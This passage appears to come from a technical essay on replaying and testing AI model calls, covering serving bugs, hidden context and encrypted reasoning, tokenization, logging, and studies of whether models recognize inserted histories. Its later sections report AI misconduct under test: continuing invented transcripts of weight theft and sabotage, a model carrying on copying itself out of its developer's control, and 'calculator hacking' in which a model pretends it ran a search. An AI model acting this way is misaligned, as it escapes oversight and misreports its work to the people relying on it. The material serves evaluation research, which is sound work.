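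Other faults are accidental, such as the three bugs described in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), which affected Claude in August and September of that year. The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window. It affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16 percent in the worst hour after the company changed how it distributed traffic. The routing was "sticky", so once a user's request went to a wrong server, their next one was likely to go there too.

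The second bug occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The third could remove the most probable token from consideration. It originated where two steps used different number formats and ranked different tokens highest. When engineers removed a workaround for this bug, they exposed a deeper fault in the code that selects the most probable tokens. That fault occurred only for certain batch sizes and configurations, and it could come or go depending on whether debugging tools were on.

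Anthropic's ordinary evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems its customers use.

### How far small differences can add up

Total variation distance gives a limit on the harm that small differences can do. Suppose two servers run the same model, and after any given context their next-token distributions are at most a distance $e$ apart. The distributions then share all but a fraction $e$ of their probability. One can imagine the servers drawing their tokens together, so that while the replies match, the next tokens also match with a probability of at least $1 - e$. Over $T$ tokens, the chance that the replies differ anywhere is at most $e$ added up $T$ times. If the replies are the same, an event such as misusing a password happens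 in both or in neither. For any event $A$, therefore,

$$|P(A) - Q(A)| \le T \cdot e$$

With $e = 0.00001$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the limit is 0.1. A model that misuses a password in 30 percent of replies on one server would do so in 20 to 40 percent on the other.

On real systems $e$ may be much larger. Ma and colleagues report the mismatch between their two programs as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, of 0.00064 per token for an ordinary model and 0.0015 for the mixture-of-experts model. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to the square root of half the divergence, so its average is at most 0.018 for the first model and 0.028 for the second. The tokens that matched in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments imply a similar ceiling of about 0.02. At $e = 0.018$ the limit passes 1 after 56 tokens and is then uninformative,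 since no probability can change by more than 1.

In practice the change is usually far smaller than the limit, which treats every differing token as if it could turn a harmless reply into a harmful one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of "the" changing to "that", which may not affect whether an answer is correct. Suppose the chance of misuse is 30 percent if the next word is "the" and 30.1 percent if it is "that", and rounding moves 2 percentage points of probability from one to the other. The overall chance of misuse then changes by 0.02 × 0.001, or 0.00002. If this happened at 10,000 tokens, the total change would be 0.2 if every change went in the same direction. If the directions varied independently, the changes would mostly cancel, and the total would typically be about 0.002.

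The limit is more accurate when one token decides the outcome. If the model uses the password only when it picks a token with a probability of 0.3, raising that token's score by 0.1 raises the rate from 30 to about 32 percent. Even this change would be hard to see in a test of 1,000 replies, where chance alone can move the observed rate by more than two percentage points.

Errors don't cancel across runs when a fault pushes every run in the same direction. Thinking Machines Lab saw a related problem in reinforcement learning, where one program samples replies from a model and another adjusts the model's weights to make the successful replies more likely. The two programs rounded differently, and without a correction the model's performance collapsed partway through training. When the company made the programs agree to the last bit, training went smoothly. A frozen model's weights don't accumulate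 errors this way, but if a bug removes the most probable token, taking more samples from the faulty server only gives a more precise estimate of the distorted rate.

### Testing on the servers that customers use

A tester doesn't need to remove these differences to get a correct measurement. Let $k$ stand for a set of serving conditions, such as the hardware, the batch sizes during a run and any bug that is present. If a share $w_k$ of real runs takes place under conditions $k$, the probability of event $A$ after context $c$ in deployment is

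$$P(A \mid c) = \sum_k w_k \, p_k(A \mid c)$$

where $p_k$ is the model's behavior under those conditions. A test that samples the conditions in the same proportions has the same sum and therefore the same probability, even though no two runs need match to the last digit. The guarantee for exact copies carries over once the serving conditions are part of what the tester copies.

Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 0.01 percent of replies on a healthy server and 5 percent on a misconfigured one (both rates are invented). If misconfigured servers handle 16 percent of requests, the share in Anthropic's worst hour, the rate in deployment is 0.84 × 0.0001 + 0.16 × 0.05, or about 0.8 percent. A tester who used only healthy servers would measure a rate about 80 times too low. Ordinary rounding would rarely cause an error this large, but a fault on a minority of servers can cause most of the dangerous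 replies when they are otherwise rare.

A private server that handles one request at a time or runs batch-invariant code gives a tester repeatable results, but only for one set of conditions. These results help show which change in a context altered the model's behavior, since rounding can't be the cause. To estimate how often a behavior occurs in deployment, the tester should send requests through the service customers use, at different times of day. Sending a thousand copies at once could fill the batches with test requests, which wouldn't happen in normal use.

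In October 2025, after users complained that OpenAI's Codex coding agent had become worse, the Codex team ran evaluations on every type of hardware it used, found slightly worse performance on some older machines and removed them (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). It also moved OpenAI's own staff to the same set-up as outside customers. A separate bug, in code that restricts which tokens the sampler may choose, had made the agent switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

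To replay a past incident, rather than estimate how often such incidents happen, a tester has to know the conditions it happened under. The Codex team built tools that trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. Without such a record, a tester might replay the incident on a server that has since been repaired, get a harmless reply every time, and wrongly conclude that the original report was mistaken.

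## What the model actually reads, and why a saved transcript falls short of it

A tester who knows which server produced a reply still needs the tokens that went into it, and a saved conversation usually holds only some of them. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), a guide for people who train agents, gives an example in which a user asks "What's 2+2?" and the assistant answers "4." The two messages come to nine tokens, but Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, receives 40. The developer didn't write the other 31, which come from the chat template, a script that turns the list of messages into a single string. It adds 15 tokens of role markers and line breaks to show where each turn begins and ends, and a 16-token system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the context, which introduces the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud.

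Anyone can print the full string for an open model. For a commercial model, the provider adds the extra text on its own servers, and Ronacher points out that each provider does this differently. For example, a developer sends tool definitions as structured data, and the provider converts them into tokens that the developer never sees.

### Text outside the visible conversation

A single line in a system prompt can change how well a model works. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt asking Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop for two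 versions of Claude. Anthropic withdrew the line after four days. A user's saved copy of a conversation from those days would not normally include the line.

Other insertions change from one call to the next. Anthropic describes harnesses that rewrite the system prompt for every request to include the current time, the remaining token budget or something new about the project. Many also add a reminder after each batch of tool results, such as that Claude hasn't updated the user in a while, and delete it before the next request so reminders don't pile up. The model receives a reminder on every call, but a transcript saved at the end of the session contains none of them. Harnesses also insert details about the user, such as the notes Claude Code keeps from earlier sessions.

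Some settings also become text. Developers can choose how much effort Claude puts into a reply, and the server writes the chosen level into the prompt, according to *Thinking*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation. This affects caching, because a server can reuse cached work only if the tokens match. In an example from Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the second request in a conversation reuses 1,370 cached tokens. The third reuses none because it raises the target for Claude's reasoning from 4,000 tokens to 8,000, and the target is part of the prompt. Claude Code lowered its default effort from high to medium in March 2026 to reduce delays, then restored it in April. A tester who replayed a March conversation at the restored default would give Claude a different prompt, even if every message were the same.

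Search results are a larger gap. Ronacher writes that providers often hide the results and how they inserted them, and return only an encrypted block that the developer must send back to continue the conversation. OpenAI's *Input Items* lists search results and the output of code the model ran among the additional fields a developer can request. A transcript may therefore contain an answer based on a web page but not the page. Even a link in the transcript may not help, since the file behind it can change.

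### Reasoning that the user cannot read

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning is in the context when they write the answer. OpenAI estimates that the reasoning may take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives developers the raw reasoning. Anthropic returns either a summary written by a different model or, by default for its newer models, an empty field. It also returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, called a signature. The developer sends the signature back with the next request, and the server decrypts it and puts the original reasoning in the prompt. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for Claude's reasoning in the logs that Claude Code saves on his computer and finding a 600-character signature and no text.

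An unreadable copy of the reasoning is enough for exact replay, as long as the server uses it the same way. Whether reasoning stays in the context depends on the model. Starting with Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, Opus and Sonnet models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns. Older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, keep it only while they work through the current turn, including any tool calls. OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-5.6, which by default receives the available reasoning from earlier turns.

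A visible transcript is a better copy of an older model's context than of a newer one's, because an older model's context drops the reasoning from finished turns and a newer one's keeps it. Suppose a newer model writes 500 tokens of visible text and 2,000 tokens of reasoning per turn. After 50 turns, the transcript holds 25,000 tokens and the context holds 125,000.

Changing models partway through a conversation can also remove reasoning. OpenAI carries it over only within a model family. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Fable 5.1, so a conversation that moves from Fable to Opus loses it, though one that moves from Opus to Fable on Anthropic's own service keeps it. If a log doesn't record which model wrote each turn, a tester can't tell which reasoning was present.

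### Two weeks of lost reasoning in Claude Code

From March 26 to April 10, 2026, a bug in Claude Code deleted much of Claude's earlier reasoning from its context. Anthropic had meant to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour, when the server no longer had the conversation in its cache and would have to process all of it again. Claude Code was supposed to clear the older reasoning once in these sessions, but it did so on every later turn and left only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using tools, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared.

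Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier edits. Users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The service that runs the model had no fault, so the same model was reading less text.

A tester who resent one of these conversations with all its reasoning would have given Claude more context than it had in the original session, and might have decided that the complaint was mistaken. Anthropic itself had trouble reproducing the problem, because an unrelated internal experiment got in the way and a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and internal use, and the company needed more than a week to find the cause. Each faulty request included an instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning, so a log of the requests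 would have contained the evidence missing from a transcript.

Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public.

### What a tester may write or change

Testers can still invent the visible messages in a history, and OpenAI shows developers how, using a knock-knock joke as an example. On newer Claude models, testers can no longer write the start of the reply, although Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended doing so to skip preambles or enforce a format. They can't write Claude's private reasoning either, because the server checks its signature to confirm that Claude produced it. If a developer types text into an empty reasoning field, the server ignores it.

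A fabricated history for a newer Claude model will have no reasoning in its invented turns, while a real history usually would. The difference is smaller for simple requests, where Claude may skip reasoning.

Since August 2026, Anthropic has also restricted changes to real histories. As Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains, the server checks that each reasoning block comes back with the system prompt, tools and messages that originally preceded it. If any of these has changed, the request fails unless the developer lets the server drop the affected blocks. The check applies to all accounts using Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies to accounts created on or after August 31. Anthropic introduced it because people could edit a conversation to make Claude print its decrypted reasoning, then use that reasoning to train other models without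 permission.

The rule allows exact replay but interferes with a useful kind of experiment. Suppose a tester wants to know whether the agent that finds its supervisor's password would behave differently if the password belonged to a colleague. Editing that detail invalidates all the reasoning blocks that come after it. If the server drops those blocks, the edited context differs from the original in two ways, and the tester can't tell which one caused any change in behavior. Removing the same blocks from the unedited version would make the comparison fair, but neither version would then match what the agent had in real use.

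A copy can pass the check without being exact. The check ignores the effort level, which is part of the prompt. It also compares only what the developer sent, so it doesn't detect when the server has deleted older turns or replaced them with a summary.

Sampling settings are easier to match. Claude Opus 4.7 and newer models reject any temperature other than the default, so testers and customers sample in the same way.

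### One word, two sets of tokens

Even a complete record of the text may not determine the tokens. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of a model that writes "HAVING" as two tokens, "H" and "AVING". If software saves the word as text and later converts it back, the tokenizer may split it into "HAV" and "ING". This can happen because the tokenizer always divides a given string the same way, while the model chooses one token at a time and can spell a word with any tokens that add up to it. The letters are the same, but the model calculates from the tokens, so its internal numbers would almost certainly differ.

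Tool calls can also change, because the harness converts the model's request into structured data and the chat template later writes it out again, perhaps with different spacing or with "False" in place of "false". vLLM warns that the conversion may repair a mistake in the model's formatting, so the transcript shows a correct request that the model didn't write. Hugging Face tested the templates of 19 model families for a related fault, in which adding a tool's result alters the text before it. Only Qwen3's template failed, because it puts an empty reasoning block before the last assistant message and drops the block once a tool result follows.

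Much of this makes no difference to a tester who resends messages through the same service. The harness normally also sends earlier replies back as text, so if the server splits "HAVING" differently on the second call, it did so in the original conversation too. The split does matter to a tester who restarts the model from the middle of a reply to see how else it might have continued, because the original context at that point contained "H" and "AVING" as separate tokens.

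The documented harm comes from reinforcement learning, where a trainer that re-tokenizes the text adjusts the weights for tokens the model never chose. vLLM says this can make training unstable, and Hugging Face describes sudden jumps in the training error. Splitting one word into different tokens would probably do little to change how often a model misuses a password, though a tester with access to the tokens could measure the effect.

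The solution is to keep the tokens. LMSYS (2026) calls this principle Token-In-Token-Out, meaning the trainer uses exactly the sequence the server read and produced. vLLM can now return all input and output token IDs with each reply.

### Who can replay a call

Suppose a firm's agent misuses a password, and both the firm and the model's developer want to replay the call. The developer has the weights, the chat template and the means to decrypt the reasoning. If it still has the conversation, which it may not, it can rebuild the token sequence, change any part of it and start the reply with any words it likes. OpenAI, for example, saves responses for 30 days by default, and customers can turn this off. If a customer does, that customer holds the encrypted reasoning and only OpenAI can decrypt it, so the two would have to cooperate to recover the full context.

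The firm can replay a call without reading all of it. If it built its own harness and saved its requests, it can resend the one that led to the incident, and the provider's server will decrypt the reasoning and add the hidden text again. The firm could collect 1,000 replies this way and measure how often the agent misuses the password, but it can't check whether the provider has changed the hidden text since the incident. If the firm bought a finished product, it may have only the transcript.

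An outside evaluator who receives the firm's log is worse off, because on Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that produced a reasoning block, or a linked account, can use it. When another account sends the block, Anthropic's server drops it and continues without an error. The evaluator then gets fluent replies from a model that lacks the agent's reasons for opening the password file. The measured rate could be too high or too low, and the replies wouldn't show which. Accounts within the same parent organization are linked automatically, so the evaluator could avoid the problem by working from an account inside the firm's organization.

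An evaluator who has an open model's weights and a log of the tokens can do everything the company could. A log of messages is less reliable, even with an open model, because the same Llama model has several chat templates, and Microsoft warns that different server programs can turn identical requests into different tokens. Microsoft adds that OpenAI's public service doesn't return token IDs.

### What a log must hold

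To let someone replay a call exactly, a log needs:

- the exact version of the model, and of its tokenizer and chat template where these are public
- the input and output as token numbers, if the server provides them
- the complete request as the harness sent it, with the system prompt, tool definitions and all messages in order, including reminders that the harness later deleted
- every item in the earlier responses, unaltered, including encrypted reasoning and search results, with the model and account that produced each one
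- the contents of linked files, images and web pages, as they were at the time
- the reasoning, effort and sampling settings, including defaults that the developer left alone and any values the service reported back
- the service's record of reasoning it dropped and of older turns it deleted or summarized
- the harness and API versions, the date and time, and whatever the provider will disclose about the hardware and serving conditions
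- the sampler's random numbers, if the aim is to get the same reply and not just the same probabilities

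## How well models recognize histories they did not write

Few testers have logs complete enough to replay exactly, and situations that have never occurred have no logs. Most fabricated histories therefore differ in wording, formatting or decisions from what the tested model would have produced. If the model detects these differences, it may behave differently than it would after a history it wrote itself.

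This is consistent with the argument for exact replay. If a tester's history matched a real one token for token, the model would be equally likely to disown either, so it can tell histories apart only where their tokens differ. Total variation distance limits how well it can do so. Let $P$ be the distribution of histories that the model itself would produce in some situation, and $Q$ the distribution of histories that a tester would write for it. Researchers often score recognition by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of foreign histories that the model disowns and the share of its own that it accepts. Guessing scores 50 percent, and the best possible score is

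$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + d_{TV}(P, Q)\right)$$

If the two distributions are the same, the distance is zero and no method beats guessing. A model can also score 50 percent on histories very unlike its own if it is bad at the task.

### Inserted opinions about coffee and video games

Wang and colleagues use the term "prefill awareness" for a model's ability to tell its own earlier output from inserted text. They measured it with trivial questions, because a model that refuses to continue a harmful text may be reacting to the harm rather than the authorship. GPT-5 wrote about 1,500 questions such as "Tea or coffee?", each in seven wordings. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

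The researchers then inserted text that argued for the option the model did not favor. For example, if Opus always chose indie games over blockbusters, the text praised blockbusters. They put the text in the model's reasoning, in the opening words of its reply, and in a complete earlier reply. The first two broke off mid-sentence, and after the third the user asked for a final choice. In the main experiment, the researchers got the text by asking the tested model to argue for that side.

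They recorded whether the model's final answer departed from the inserted position, which they call resistance. To measure detection, they then told the model that someone might have tampered with its earlier messages, asked whether it had written all of them, and required an immediate answer of "me" or "not me". These are the results for Opus 4.5:

| Where the text was inserted | Detected | Detected, but went along with it | Resisted, but did not detect |
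|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening words of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus never disowned text it had written. Its balanced accuracy for tampered reasoning was 67.6 percent, so by the formula above, the tampered and untampered texts were at least 0.35 apart. It resisted tampered reasoning 48.6 percent of the time.

A model can evidently resist a text without calling it foreign, or call it foreign without resisting it. In one case, the inserted opening broke off partway through the claim that color-coded folders engage the brain in ways that text labels simply cannot match. Opus supplied the last two words, "cannot match", and then recommended text labels. Across the eight models in the experiment, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

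Detection and resistance also have different causes. When another model reworded the inserted text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus detected it rose by a factor of 4.7, but Opus's resistance hardly changed. When the text opposed Opus's preference rather than agreeing with it, the odds of resistance were 32 times as high, and the odds of detection only 1.7 times as high. Opus seems to go back to the answer it would have given anyway, whoever wrote the argument against it, while whether it calls a text foreign depends more on the text's style.

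How much tampering Opus detected depended heavily on how the researchers asked. It detected less when they asked only whether it had written every word, without mentioning tampering. It detected more when they let it reason first or listed signs to look for, and under the strongest prompting it caught 95 percent of the tampered reasoning. A warning at the start of the conversation raised both detection and resistance, but it also made Opus back away from its own untampered earlier reply in 12 percent of cases, up from 1 percent.

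Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Google's Gemma 3, almost never detected inserted text. But when the researchers had that text rewritten in cute internet slang full of stutters and "uwu", Gemma flagged 96 percent of it as not its own, compared with only 1 percent of text in capital letters with rows of exclamation marks. A model that scores no better than chance on ordinary insertions may still detect a large enough difference in style.

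### Tags, test results and other clues

When Opus detected tampered reasoning, 97 percent of its explanations cited the structure of the text, chiefly a visible marker that opened the reasoning. Outsiders can't write into Claude's private reasoning, so the researchers had put a marked block of reasoning in the visible answer. Opus rarely writes such blocks there when answering casual questions, so much of the 34 percent may come from the method of insertion. When Opus detected inserted opening words, 77 percent of its explanations mentioned a voice unlike Claude's. When it detected a complete inserted earlier reply, half mentioned a contradiction with the later answer.

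Most of these clues disappear when the insertions imitate the model's own style. The researchers gave each model five of its own untampered answers and asked it to write the insertions in the same style. Opus's detection rates fell from 34, 35 and 9 percent to 6, 0 and 0 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's detection of tampered reasoning fell from 89 percent to 4 percent. Resistance also fell, but by less.

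Records of agents at work often contain clues of this kind. Wang and colleagues had six models fix software bugs, carry out simulated office tasks and chat with simulated users, then asked models whether they had written the transcripts. On bug fixes, Opus 4.5 scored a balanced accuracy of 80 percent with one wording of the question and 52 percent with another. On chats, Opus 4.5 was near chance, while GPT-5.2 did well.

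GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini models were also more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the bug fix had worked. When shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed it and wrote that it remembered "the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, denied writing most of its own successful repairs. These answers depend on a model's willingness to take credit as well as its ability to recognize its own work.

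Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute software that ran the tests, also added a clue to who had written the messages. GPT-5.2's saved messages carried an identifier from OpenAI's server, and when Inspect reloaded them for another model, it turned the identifier into a coded tag at the end of each message. The tag appeared in the raw request but not in Inspect's viewer. Opus 4.5 cited it as a reason for saying it hadn't written a message. With the tags removed, Opus's answers about chat transcripts shifted by 24 percentage points. Its answers about bug fixes shifted by 8.5 points in the other direction, but that is four transcripts out of 47 and may be chance. Testers can catch such tags by comparing the raw requests.

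In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 public conversations, after replacing one assistant reply in some of them with another model's. The original replies came from public datasets, so the experiment measures whether a model notices a change of author more than whether it recognizes its own writing. When Opus 4.6 rated its suspicion of each reply from 0 to 100, it rated a replaced reply higher than an original one about 80 percent of the time. Some older OpenAI models did worse than chance. Asking a different model to imitate the original author's style did not make the replaced replies harder to detect, and several models found them slightly more suspicious. The examples from the tested model were therefore probably what made imitation work in the earlier experiment.

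Models rarely mention tampering unless asked. When the researchers simply told the 14 models to continue the conversations, each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1 percent of its replies. In one conversation, about a Holocaust denier, the researchers had inserted a reply about a software package. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100 percent when asked, but in a separate run it continued the conversation without mentioning the inserted reply. In one of the few exceptions, the assistant in the transcript had bragged about committing fraud, and Opus 4.5 replied that it would not actually say such things.

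### How the difference enters the calculation

Researchers can also look for recognition without asking the model anything, by measuring how uncertain it is about the next token. Entropy expresses this uncertainty as one number:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$, and entropy is measured in nats. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. The support agent whose four actions had probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019 had an entropy of 0.96 nats.

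*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that the entropy of chat models is three to four times lower on their own text than on other text. Llama-3.1-70B had a median of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web pages. Web pages differ from chats in many ways besides authorship, so the researchers also had five models answer the same 20 questions, then had each model read all five sets of answers as if they were its own. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. Llama before any assistant training showed almost no difference.

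The difference grew with model size, from none in models with about 2 billion weights to 0.1–0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion, so finding no effect in a small model doesn't rule one out in a large model. In OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of training, the difference first appeared after the stage that teaches a model to imitate example replies, and only for text in the assistant's turns. Later stages extended it to text in other positions.

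Part of the explanation is surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave a token before reading it. A probability of 0.5 gives a surprise of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. When a model samples its own text, the average surprise of the tokens equals the entropy of its predictions. This need not hold for text from another author, which often contains more tokens to which the model gave a low probability.

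Asvin G. and Lindsey tested the effect by holding a context fixed, adding one token of varying likelihood and measuring the entropy of the next prediction. With $S$ for the token's surprise and $\Delta H$ for the change in entropy, the results roughly fit a straight line:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The slope $a$ was similar in chats and on web pages. The constant $\beta$ was near zero on web pages and strongly negative in chats, so in a chat the model becomes more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. A much more surprising token raises the entropy again. The researchers also found a direction in Llama's hidden states that corresponds to surprise. When they shifted the states along it, the entropy rose or fell accordingly, so surprise is a cause of the change.

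Foreign text could therefore distort a test in either direction. If the extra uncertainty works like a higher temperature, it makes unlikely actions more likely. For example, doubling the support agent's temperature raises the probability of its least likely action, denying the request, from 1.9 to 7.9 percent. If the rare action is the harmful one, a fabricated history could make the model look worse than it is.

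Explicit detection works differently. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B open-ended prompts, such as one to think of a food and say why it is interesting, and sometimes started the answer themselves with "Haggis is". They told Llama that there was a 50 percent chance of such an insertion and, after the answer, asked whether one had occurred. They then replaced the question's KV cache with the cache from a question that asked Llama to describe haggis. The text stayed the same, but the cached question now matched the inserted answer.

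Swapping the cache made Llama stop reporting the insertion. The probability of the verdict "prefilled" fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 across five topics to below 0.01 for four of them and 0.16 for the fifth. The opposite swap made Llama report an insertion when there had been none, in all eight topics tested. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, just before Llama began its analysis, so Llama seems to compare the question with the answer only when it needs to give a verdict. Llama's representation of surprise plays no part in this, because the swap had no effect when the researchers kept only the part along the directions for surprise and entropy.

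This experiment gave Llama a cache that did not match its tokens, which a tester can't do by sending only text. In ordinary use, the model works out what it would have answered from the question itself, so a tester who types the real question above a reply the model didn't write also gives it evidence that the reply is not its own.

Lindsey had found something similar in Claude Opus 4.1. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he gave the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, Opus usually called it an accident. He then repeated the test, adding the pattern of internal activity associated with "bread" while Opus read the sentence. Opus now often said it had meant the word and made up a reason. Adding another word's pattern, or adding the right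 pattern after the answer, did not have this effect.

Lindsey concludes that Opus checks a record of what it had been about to say. Some results of this kind may have a simpler explanation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) mentions a study in which Lederman and Mahowald ask whether models with added activity merely detect that the text looks unusual given that activity. Either way, the model judges authorship by comparing text with its own expectations, and in an ordinary call it computes both from the tokens.

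The models in these studies are much less capable than current ones, and Asvin G. and Lindsey used short, simple prompts. They point out that an agent's context mixes its own output with files and tool results written by others, and that nobody has measured recognition in such a mixture.

### Continuing a record of misconduct

Recognition matters most for continuation tests, which measure whether a model goes on with misconduct it appears to have begun. In the version by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 500 transcripts of agents doing things such as stealing a model's weights or sabotaging research, and revised them until Claude Sonnet 4 judged them realistic. The researchers cut each transcript in its last quarter, just before a message that contained misconduct, and had the tested model write the next message. Claude Sonnet 4 then graded whether it continued the misconduct and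 whether it admitted that the earlier actions were wrong.

GPT-5.2 avoided continuing in about 94 percent of cases, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 58 percent. Admissions were rarer, occurring in about 48 percent of cases for Opus 4.5 and fewer than 10 percent for most models. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute later used a similar method to study whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

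After each continuation, Wang and colleagues asked the model whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88 percent of the transcripts. Those answers were correct, since Gemini had written the messages, but they don't show how well Opus can tell the difference. A model that denied writing anything harmful would have scored at least as high. A control would need transcripts of serious misconduct that Opus had committed, and the researchers could not readily get it to produce any.

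The result still raises the possibility that a model passes such a test because it doesn't take the history for its own, and would carry on if it did. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's safety tests, gives some reason to worry about this. Once the model believed it had begun copying itself out of the company's control, it generally continued. Anthropic described this as too much deference to the user, in this case an earlier instance of the model. A model with that tendency would behave worse after a history it takes for its own than after one it doesn't.

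Suppose a model continues the misconduct in 6 percent of the transcripts and disowns 88 percent of them. If disowning makes no difference, the rate after a real history of the same kind would also be 6 percent. If disowning always prevents misconduct, all the failures come from the 12 percent of transcripts that the model accepted. It continued the misconduct in half of those, so a model that always accepted its history would fail half the time. The test alone can't show where between 6 and 50 percent the true rate lies.

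This can happen without scheming if a model is merely more cautious after unfamiliar text. Deliberately passing the test would be much harder. Wang and colleagues note that a misaligned model would have to distinguish its real misconduct from invented misconduct every time, object to all the invented cases, and never object to a real one.

Several findings suggest that disowning is not the main reason for the good behavior. Opus answered "not me" only when asked directly, after it had written its continuation, and Llama, at least, seems to make the comparison behind such an answer only when asked. Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence when they repeated the preference test with 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking. Opus's resistance to tampered reasoning rose from 49 to 87 percent, while its balanced accuracy at detecting the tampering fell from 67 to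 53 percent, close to chance. When Opus objected, it called the question leading or described the inserted text as its own mistake, and it almost never attributed the text to someone else, so a model can abandon a bad position while treating it as its own.

This is good evidence about short answers to ethical questions but weaker evidence about an agent 50 steps into a theft, where the sunk effort and unfinished task may affect the model differently. Testers can reduce the doubt by stripping tags from the transcripts and having the tested model rewrite the assistant turns using examples of its own work. If it then disowns far fewer transcripts but still refuses to continue them, something other than disowning them kept it from misbehaving. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers measure detection and resistance separately for each new model, which is sensible because the results varied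 so much between models.

Results for Opus 4.5 also don't transfer directly to later versions of Claude, for which testers can insert only complete earlier replies. Opus 4.5 detected 9 percent of these inserted replies by default, but a newer Claude could also notice that the invented replies lack reasoning.

### Replaying real conversations

A tester can use real histories instead of inventing them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT. The company takes conversations that users had with a released model, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Other models then grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave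 after release, which OpenAI can then check.

OpenAI tested replay on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When a behavior's rate changed by at least half with a new model, replay predicted the direction 84 percent of the time, and its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and acts as though it had run a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

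When a conversation already contains replies, the method gives the new model a history it didn't write, because those replies came from the previous model. Williams and colleagues measured the resulting error by having GPT-5.4 continue both GPT-5.2's conversations and, after the release, its own. Without any other sources of error, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which includes the effect of changes in what users were asking. The bigger errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from differences between the test system and the real service. For ordinary conversations and closely related models, then, who wrote the history seems to matter less than the system that runs the test.

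To check whether replayed conversations look like tests, OpenAI also had GPT-5.2 judge, in a separate call, whether each conversation came from real use or an evaluation. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations as evaluations, 5.4 percent of the real ones, and at least 98.9 percent of the material from conventional tests. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, so the result shows that replay of a model's own history hardly differs from real use. It doesn't show how a model responds to a history written by a different model.

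Replay needs real conversations, most of which belong to the companies. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) discuss public chat data as an alternative for governments and independent researchers. Williams and colleagues had OpenAI's newer models continue 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the earlier replies. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.8 for forecasts from recent private data. The public data also came from an earlier set of users and topics, so the difference is at most a rough indication of how much harm a history written by a very different model does.

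A sample of real conversations contains few or no rare events, so it probably lacks the situations that continuation tests examine, such as a model halfway through stealing its own weights.

### Letting the model write its own history

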